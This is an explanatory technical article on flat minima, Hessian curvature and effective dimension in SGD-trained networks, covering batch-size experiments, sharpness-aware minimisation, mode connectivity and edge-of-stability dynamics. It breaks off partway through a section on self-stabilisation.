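# Flat minima and low effective dimension in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

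## Loss landscapes, curvature and the meanings of "few directions"

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters that fits the training data well and continues to fit it nearly as well after small changes to the parameters. A related property is low effective dimension, which means that only a few of the millions or billions of directions in which the parameters could move matter much. Researchers have offered both properties as explanations of why neural networks predict well on data outside their training set. Both are also relevant to how far engineers can compress a network and which parts are worth studying to understand what it computes.

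### Loss, gradient and batch noise

A network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the right answers on the training data. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so one can picture the loss as a height above a space with one axis per parameter. The surface formed by these heights is called the loss landscape. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, point out that the dataset and architecture fix the whole landscape before training begins, and that the training algorithm determines only the path across it. They also warn that intuitions from hills and valleys in three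 dimensions can fail badly in a million dimensions.

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent (GD) moves the parameters in the opposite direction by subtracting the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. Full-batch GD computes the gradient on all the training data at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the difference between them at any one step is batch noise, which tends to be larger for smaller batches. Because of this noise, SGD can keep moving at a point where the full gradient is zero and GD would stop.

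### Curvature and the Hessian

Near a point θ in parameter space, a small displacement δ changes the loss according to the second-order approximation

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With p parameters the Hessian has p rows and p columns. Its eigenvectors are p mutually perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². A direction with a large λ is steep and one with λ near zero is flat.

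Researchers commonly use two summaries of the Hessian. Sharpness is its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. The trace is the sum of its eigenvalues and determines the average curvature across all directions. At a minimum, a step of length t in a random direction raises the loss by about t² times the trace, divided by 2p, where p is the number of parameters. Some papers also call the trace "sharpness", and their figures are not comparable with those for the largest eigenvalue.

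Sharpness also limits the learning rate. On a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, each GD step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side. Classical proofs that GD converges assume a sharpness below 2/η, but real training often runs at or slightly above this value (Gan, 2026, *Product-Stability*).

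### A network with two weights

The smallest two-layer network has one input x, one weight w₁ in the first layer and one weight w₂ in the second, and its output is w₁w₂x. Suppose the training data consist of one example with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). The network computes the same function at every point on this curve, with its output equal to its input.

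The gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1) times the vector (w₂, w₁). The Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 in both off-diagonal entries. It is a special case of the matrix that *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) gives for losses that depend on the product of two weights. On the curve of minima, w₁w₂ = 1, so the off-diagonal entries equal 1, the determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, and the trace is w₁² + w₂². The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, so the eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The flat direction runs along the curve, and the steep direction, (w₂, w₁), is perpendicular to it.

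The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), the lowest value on the curve, and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to the second weight at (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) doubles the output and raises the loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20, so GD that starts close to (1, 1) will settle on the curve there, while GD that starts close to (10, 0.1) will generally move away from it.

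A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss does not rise at second order. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) follows the flat eigenvector, but the curve bends away from it, and the loss rises to ½t⁴, or 0.00005 for t = 0.1. Moving along the curve does not change the loss. Degeneracy is the general name for directions or surfaces in parameter space along which the loss does not change.

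The example also shows how batch noise relates to curvature. If we replace the single target with two examples whose targets are 0.9 and 1.1, the average loss only gains a constant 0.005, so the minima don't move. But with batches of one example, the gradient SGD uses on the curve is no longer zero. It is ±0.1 (w₂, w₁), with the sign depending on which example SGD draws. This noise points exactly along the steep direction. Its length is about 0.14 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), so it is largest where the minimum is sharpest. A real network has many outputs and many examples, and its noise need not align this closely with its curvature.

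Much of this geometry also holds in larger models. Gan proves that for any smooth loss of the product w₁w₂, the sharpness at a minimum is (w₁² + w₂²) times the loss's second derivative with respect to that product, and so can be arbitrarily large. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) extends the eigenvalue formula to cases where vectors x and y replace the two weights, where the largest eigenvalue is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² and the smallest is 0. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, study matrix factorisation, where the minimisers again form a surface of varying curvature. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that linear networks with one neuron per layer reproduce the main sharpness changes seen in practical training. In many realistic networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and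 dividing the next layer's by 10 also changes the sharpness but not the function, which is the basis of a well-known objection to explanations based on flatness.

### The puzzle of generalisation

A network generalises when it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Classical statistics gives a reason to expect a model with more parameters than data points to generalise poorly, since it has room to memorise the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks can memorise their training data. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, replaced the training labels with random ones, and trained standard networks with the usual settings. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images, reached 100% training accuracy on the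 random labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 86% on test images without any of the aids against overfitting that the paper lists, and up to 89% with some of them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the network were in effect choosing from a simple class of functions, as the classical account holds, it should have failed to fit the random labels. An explanation based only on the architecture or the number of parameters applies equally to both runs, so it cannot account for the gap between them. The experiment does not rule out other explanations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several, including the size of the weights, compressibility and a bias in the training algorithm.

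Networks generalise even though their loss landscapes also contain minima that fit the training set but do badly on new data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) found such a minimum by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra images drawn from the same source as the training set. On photographs of house numbers, the resulting network classified every training image correctly but only 28.2% of test images. Ordinary training from the same initial weights gave 97.1% on the test images. Something must distinguish the minima that ordinary training reaches from the bad ones.

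### Flat minima as short descriptions

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space in which the error stays low and the network's function hardly changes. Many of the weights in such a region can be specified with low precision, so they take few bits to describe. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected this with the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. They argued that a flat minimum is therefore a simple model, and that simple models overfit less.

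To make the idea computable, they drew a box around each low-error weight vector, with edges parallel to the weight axes and as long as possible without changing the outputs too much. The number of bits needed to specify the weights is then the negative logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. The encoding repeatedly halves the interval of values a weight might take, writing one bit for each halving, and stops once the remaining interval lies within the tolerance. Specifying a weight ten times more precisely takes about 3.3 more bits.

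In the two-weight network, the minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have equally long descriptions, even though the second is fifty times as sharp. At (10, 0.1), the second weight must be specified ten times as precisely as at (1, 1), because the first weight multiplies any error in it by 10. The first weight needs only a tenth of the precision, so the two differences cancel and the boxes have equal volume. The cancellation is only partial when layers contain different numbers of weights.

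Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm, flat minimum search, that adds the description length to the loss as a penalty, and they used ordinary gradient training as the baseline. In one test they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, with 9.27% as the lowest achievable error rate. The ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and the networks from flat minimum search between 0.00 and 0.25 points. This is evidence that searching for flatness can help on a small problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not claim that ordinary training finds flat minima. The idea that SGD finds flat regions unaided came later and needs separate evidence.

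Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that classical description-length theory assumes different parameters always give different functions. Even the two-weight network violates this assumption. They extend the theory to models that violate it, and in the extended theory degeneracy replaces the Hessian's curvature as the main influence on description length.

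### Five meanings of "few directions"

A minimum's steepness and its number of steep directions are separate properties. The two-weight network has one steep and one flat direction at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A standard way to count steep directions, which *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) credits to David MacKay, is to sum λ/(λ + ε) over all the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above the cutoff ε adds nearly 1, and one far below it adds nearly 0. With ε = 0.1, the count is 0.95 at the flatter minimum, (1, 1), and 0.999 at the sharper one, (10, 0.1).

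Researchers have meant at least five different things by saying that a network depends on few directions. One is that the loss is steep in only a few directions.

1. The Hessian has few steep directions. In networks that sort inputs into classes, about as many eigenvalues stand clear of the rest as there are classes; the span of their eigenvectors is the dominant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it is the bulk subspace.
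2. Gradients stay within few directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that soon after training starts the gradient lies almost wholly inside the dominant subspace.
3. Training succeeds in a small subspace. Li and colleagues confined a digit classifier with 199,210 parameters to a random subspace of about 750 dimensions and still reached 90% of its normal accuracy, so 750 is its intrinsic dimension.
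4. The low-loss region has a small volume exponent. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats that power, the learning coefficient, as a measure of complexity; it is half the number of parameters when the Hessian has full rank, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), and lower when there is redundancy.
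5. Predictions vary along few dimensions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared the outputs of 151,407 snapshots of networks in training and found that three dimensions captured 76% of their measure of the differences.

The number of steep directions in the loss can differ from the number of random directions needed to train a network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, a small fully connected network has about ten steep directions, but Li and colleagues needed about 750 random directions to train a similar network. That figure hardly changed when they varied the network's width and depth.

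The direction of the gradient does not reliably show where learning takes place. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) kept only the part of each SGD update that lay in the dominant subspace, and the loss stopped falling. When they kept only the small remainder, in the bulk subspace, training worked as well as with the full update.

Counting steep directions and measuring the volume of the low-loss region can give different effective dimensions, even with two weights. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the region with loss below ε is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its width shrinks as the square root of ε, so the volume exponent is ½, which matches one steep direction. If the target is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂)². Both Hessian eigenvalues are then zero at the origin, so no direction there is steep, but the volume exponent is still ½, apart from a logarithmic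 factor.

Mao and colleagues count dimensions in the space of a network's predictions, not its parameters. Their CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.3 million to 43.9 million parameters, yet the predictions of all of them lay on the same low-dimensional surface. How the different kinds of dimension relate is also unsettled for large language models. Urdshals and colleagues cite a model with 335 million parameters for which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to learn a new task to 90% of full performance, and they say it is unclear how that figure relates to the effective dimension of the whole model.

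## Training experiments that vary batch size, noise and optimiser

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reached flat minima by adding a penalty to the loss. Later researchers claimed that ordinary SGD reaches them without this penalty because batch noise steers training towards flat regions, and that networks in those regions generalise better. Experiments have tested both claims by changing one part of the training procedure, such as the batch size or the optimiser, and comparing the resulting networks.

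### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known experimental support comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Large batches let many processors share the work of computing one gradient, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on test data. To find out why, Keskar and colleagues trained two fully connected networks and four convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across an image. The small batches held 256 examples and the large ones 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The optimiser was Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving, and the figures below are averages over five random starting points.

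Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so Keskar and colleagues instead searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. They expressed the rise from the loss at the centre as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. The box extended 0.001 × (|w| + 1) to either side of each weight w.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Loss rise, small batch | Loss rise, large batch |
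|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

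Training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so the large-batch networks had not failed to fit the data. In all six cases they were sharper and less accurate on the test set, but the sizes of the two effects don't match well. On MNIST the loss rise was 167 times as large with large batches, while test accuracy fell by 0.22 points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network the loss rise was only nine times as large, and accuracy fell by 3.13 points. Test accuracy can fall further on some tasks than on others, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against a link between sharpness and test accuracy. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose sharply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

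Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they reach one too wide to leave. To test this, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), saved the weights after each epoch, and restarted from each saved point with large batches. Restarts from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima and generalised no better than large-batch training throughout, while restarts from later epochs generalised better. This fits the proposal, but also any account in which the early part of training matters most. Data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap between large and small batches, but the large-batch minima were still relatively sharp, which counts against the view that sharpness was the whole cause of the gap.

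### Learning rate and number of updates

A network trained for a fixed number of epochs makes fewer updates when its batches are larger. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that this shortage of updates, not the batch size itself, causes the loss of accuracy in large-batch training. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network) and changed the large-batch procedure in three stages.

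"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) made three adjustments when increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096. It first multiplied the learning rate by about 5.7, the square root of the increase in batch size. The random part of an SGD update has a covariance roughly proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M is the batch size, so this scaling keeps the noise in each update roughly the same. It then changed batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using their mean and spread over the current batch, by computing these statistics over blocks of 128 examples within the large batch. Finally, it trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that large-batch and small-batch training made the same number of updates.

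For ResNet-44, a 44-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with unadjusted large batches. The larger learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, the change to batch normalisation then raised it to 90.50%, and the extra epochs finally raised it to 93.07%. With all three changes, five of the six networks compared, which included three of Keskar and colleagues' designs, exceeded their small-batch accuracy, and the sixth was 0.13 points below it.

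Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing to train at a high learning rate after the validation error had levelled off improved the final accuracy, although the benefit appeared only when they later lowered the rate. A plateau in the loss was therefore a poor sign that training was complete, so short training remains a possible explanation for the results of Keskar and colleagues, who had trained until the loss stopped improving.

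These results are consistent with the idea that flat minima generalise better. Hoffer and colleagues observed that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. They reasoned that if a minimum of width d lies at least a distance d away, the number of updates needed to reach it grows exponentially with d. Their argument assumes that flatness matters, and their tables give accuracies but not sharpness. They also did not remove the noise, because the larger learning rate restored it. They got similar results when they left the learning rate unchanged and multiplied each example's gradient by a random factor averaging one.

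The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 when the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size after a gradual warm-up. On CIFAR-10, however, Hoffer and colleagues found that this proportional rule worked less well than the square-root rule.

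### Training without batch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch, which removes batch noise. With settings tuned for SGD, test accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with SGD itself. They then added changes to the training procedure one at a time.

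| Training procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed over smaller blocks of data | 3,000 | 95.68% |

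Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25, and so prevents very large steps. The penalty comes from earlier theoretical work showing that SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) × average over batches of ‖∇L_batch(θ)‖².

The extra term is small when the gradient is close to zero on each batch. Full-batch training lacks this implicit penalty, so Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly, computing it over fixed blocks of 128 images and then of 32. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had the penalty's benefit.

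The training procedure still cropped and flipped the images at random. Without cropping and flipping, modified full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, against 84.32% for SGD with its default settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning. Geiping and colleagues also trained on ten fixed, altered copies of the dataset made in advance, which removed the remaining randomness from full-batch training. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

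Batch noise is therefore not necessary for SGD-level accuracy, at least on this dataset. Something that imitates its effect may still be necessary, since clipping and longer training alone left a gap of nearly two points. Injecting noise didn't help much. Full-batch training with SGD's settings reached 79.25% with random multiplicative noise and only 61.41% with additive noise. The experiment doesn't settle whether flatness matters for generalisation, because plots of the loss along a random direction showed that clipping and the penalty also led to flatter minima.

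### Guessing the weights at random

If minima that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data, almost any method that fits the data should find one. Huang and colleagues trained VGG13, a convolutional network, with eleven gradient-based optimisers and two that used no gradients, and all thirteen networks generalised far better than a linear model. A linear model is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that much of the network's ability to generalise doesn't depend on the particular optimiser.

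In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by random guessing. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Coin flips would classify 32 images correctly into two classes about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and although random networks succeed more often, the experiments had to stay small. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. Chiang and colleagues showed that the same network could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Guessing rarely found such solutions, and its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

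Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only when their losses were similar after the weights were rescaled. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better in an overall comparison, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights normally used in practice, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing did not change. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and the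 gradient becomes too small for SGD to improve further. Guessing is unaffected because the scale of a layer's weights does not change which class gets the highest score. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them.

On this evidence, the architecture alone raises accuracy from 50%, the chance level, to about 83%, and SGD adds another 13 points. That further gain may not come from batch noise, because Peleg and Hein compared SGD (with batches of two) with guessing, not with full-batch descent. Following a gradient from small initial weights might be enough. Widening the network helped SGD but barely affected guessing, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from training. Adding layers hurt guessing and did not help SGD, so the harm from depth on such small training sets seems to come from the architecture.

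*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* attributes the success of guessing weights at random to the loss landscape. *Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes this explanation and instead credits the way weights determine functions, arguing that random weights usually give simple functions and that simple functions that fit the data tend to generalise. The result held when squared error replaced the usual classification loss, but not when the network was replaced with an architecture designed to lack the bias towards simple functions.

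Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of the claim for networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d closely matches the rule behind the data. A larger network, of width W and depth D, has weights bounded in size and drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network errs by more than a set tolerance is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof depends on the number of ways to build the small network into the large one. Each way leaves many weights free to vary, so the settings that closely match the rule occupy a large volume.

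The larger network has roughly W²D weights. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 10 million, while wdWD is 300,000. The bound still gets worse as W grows, so it does not explain why wider networks often do better in practice. No practical algorithm draws weights in this way. The theorem shows that good generalisation can arise without help from an optimiser if the data have a simple explanation.

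Researchers have also returned to random search to adapt pretrained models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, which tries many random changes to a pretrained model's weights and selects those that do well on a task. On some tasks, most of the random changes raised accuracy. The starting weights came from ordinary training, so these results provide little evidence about whether pretraining could work without gradients.

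### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Instead of removing noise, one can try to produce flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaces the loss at the current weights with the highest loss nearby:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

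The radius ρ is a small number chosen in advance. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.1, the highest loss within that radius is about 0.011 for the minimum at (1, 1) and 0.5 for the one at (10, 0.1), so the new objective strongly favours the flatter minimum.

Finding the true maximum at every step would cost too much, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ. For a short step the loss rises fastest along g, so the worst nearby point is approximately θ + ρg/‖g‖. In the two-weight network at (2, 0.6), g is (0.12, 0.40) and this point is about (2.03, 0.70).
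2. Compute the gradient again at that point. Here it is about (0.29, 0.83).
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary descent step using the second gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to about (1.97, 0.52), while plain gradient descent would have moved them to (1.99, 0.56).

Each update in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update. In practice, both gradients come from a batch. Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and in fine-tuning pretrained models. But Geiping and colleagues tried SAM in their full-batch experiments and found no significant improvement.

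Even where SAM helps, lower sharpness may not be the reason. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines a task in which the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and the correct answer depends only on whether two particular entries match. Wen, Li and Ma proved that for a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), every network with the lowest possible Hessian trace generalises. With bias terms in the first layer, some network with the lowest possible trace gives wrong answers on every input outside the training set. Whether flatness guarantees generalisation can therefore depend on a small change of architecture. They also found cases where such bad flat networks exist but sharpness-minimising algorithms still reach good ones, so some other property of the algorithms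 must determine which solution they reach.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines how fine-tuning a pretrained language model on new material, or storing its weights at lower precision, can damage abilities the model already had. Using SAM during pretraining reduced this damage for a given amount of new learning or compression, although it did not always lower the pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final phase of declining learning rates had similar effects, and all three reduced measures of sharpness. Flatness matters more directly here than in generalisation because fine-tuning and rounding both move the weights. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or preference tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM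 to preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Paths between minima and entropic confinement

In 2018, two research groups found that curved paths of low loss often connect networks trained from different random starting points. This property, called mode connectivity, conflicts with the high barriers between minima that the picture of SGD escaping from one basin to another suggests. It also raises the question of why SGD doesn't move along the paths. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, propose that curvature combined with noise keeps it from doing so.

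They illustrate the mechanism with a valley whose loss is V(x, y) = ½g(y)x². The floor, at x = 0, is level, but the curvature of the walls, g(y), varies along the valley. Random noise of strength T keeps pushing the position up the walls, so x² averages T/g(y). The slope of V along y is ½g′(y)x², so the average force along the valley is proportional to −T × g′(y)/g(y). This force points towards the wider parts of the valley and vanishes without noise. Physicists call such a force entropic. On the curve of minima in the two-weight network, it would push the weights towards (1, 1).

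Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in real networks by training copies of a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. They joined pairs of minima by a path, made of a chain of intermediate networks that behaves as if linked by springs, and adjusted the chain to lower its loss. The intermediate networks often had lower loss than the minima at the ends, but their sharpness and Hessian trace were higher. They then placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD, moving the weights back to the path after every 15 updates. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the noise explanation predicts.

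Di Carlo and colleagues also tested when the confinement sets in. They trained a ResNet-20 for varying numbers of epochs, then made two copies and finished training them on differently ordered data. When they made the copies early in training, the loss was high on the straight line between the two trained networks. This barrier faded when they made the copies later, but a hump in curvature along the line persisted to later copying times. They found the same pattern with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

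This is some of the most direct evidence that batch noise pushes networks towards flat regions, because the loss is nearly constant along the path and so cannot explain the drift. However, it only concerns SGD that is regularly corrected back to the path. Without the correction, SGD moved off in other directions. The method of constructing paths might also favour ones that are sharp in the middle, although straight lines between the copied networks showed similar humps. Di Carlo and colleagues conjecture that confinement keeps SGD away from minima that generalise badly.

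### What changes along with the noise

These experiments are best at showing that a factor is unnecessary. A single noise-free run that matches SGD's accuracy can show that batch noise isn't needed to reach that accuracy in that setting. Showing that flatness causes generalisation is much harder, because an experimenter would have to change the flatness and hold everything else fixed.

Experiments can't vary batch size alone, because a batch 32 times as large means either 1/32 as many updates for a fixed number of epochs or 32 times as many passes through the data for a fixed number of updates. Raising the learning rate η by a factor of 5.7 (√32) to restore the noise also lowers the stability threshold 2/η by the same factor, which can limit sharpness even in full-batch training.

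The size of the weights also affects measured flatness. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to those weights by 10 and the curvature by 100. A procedure that lets the weights grow can therefore produce minima that look flatter without changing the function. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which increases the curvature and makes a given learning rate act like a larger one. Geiping and colleagues point out that for this reason the effective learning rate in their 3,000-update runs did not fall, although the nominal rate did.

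In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate such influences. They take the difference between a network's actual updates and those its loss gradient alone would produce, treat it as the gradient of a hidden penalty, and fit a formula to that penalty. Researchers can then remove the ingredient under study, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), retrain with the fitted penalty in its place, and compare the two networks. Retraining is essential because a penalty that matches the gradients closely may still lead to a different network.

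## Measurements of curvature during training

Most of the experiments on batch size and optimisers compared networks after training. Researchers who track curvature during training have found that sharpness usually rises, and that the learning rate limits how high it can get.

### The stability limit

The gradient of the loss ½λx² is λx, so each step of gradient descent (GD) with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, and GD diverges once λ exceeds 2/η. On a quadratic loss with many parameters, the same rule holds separately along each Hessian eigenvector, so one eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make GD diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, where GD converges with η = 0.09 (2/η ≈ 22.2) and diverges with η = 0.11 (2/η ≈ 18.2).

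In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, where the curvature limit is 20, each step near (1, 1) multiplies the error along the steep direction by 0.8. Near (10, 0.1) the factor is about −9, so an error of 0.001 in the second weight grows to about 0.73 in three steps, after which the weights diverge.

If the sharpness is only slightly too high, GD can recover. The minimum at (5, 0.2) has a sharpness of 25.04. GD started from (5, 0.21) is unstable, as the quadratic approximation predicts. It overshoots further at almost every step, and after twelve steps the network outputs 5.1 instead of 1 for the input 1. But these swings also shrink the first weight, which lowers the curvature. The quadratic approximation does not predict this effect, which lets GD settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8.

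### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that when neural networks are trained with full-batch GD, the sharpness usually rises to the limit even when it starts far below it. They first trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate so low that the limit was 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training, which they called progressive sharpening. The effect was weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness fell again at the end of training, because this loss has little curvature once the network classifies the examples by a wide margin.

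When Cohen and colleagues approximated GD with infinitely small steps for a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. GD would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout. But it trained the same network in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5.

To see what happens at the limit, Cohen and colleagues trained the small network with η = 0.01, which puts 2/η at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and after about 215 more steps the loss jumped. But GD did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. They named this regime the edge of stability and also found it in convolutional networks and a transformer language model. When they cut the learning rate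 from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only near the new limit, so the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down.

Curvature can reach the limit in more than one direction at once. Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, found about nine such directions on CIFAR-10, one fewer than the number of classes, and the same relation held after he removed some of the classes. The gradient concentrated in these steep directions when the network reached the limit.

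### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained how GD avoids diverging. They kept the third-order term of the loss, which describes how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step then changes them as follows:

x → −(1 + ηs)x

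s → s + η(α − ½βx²)

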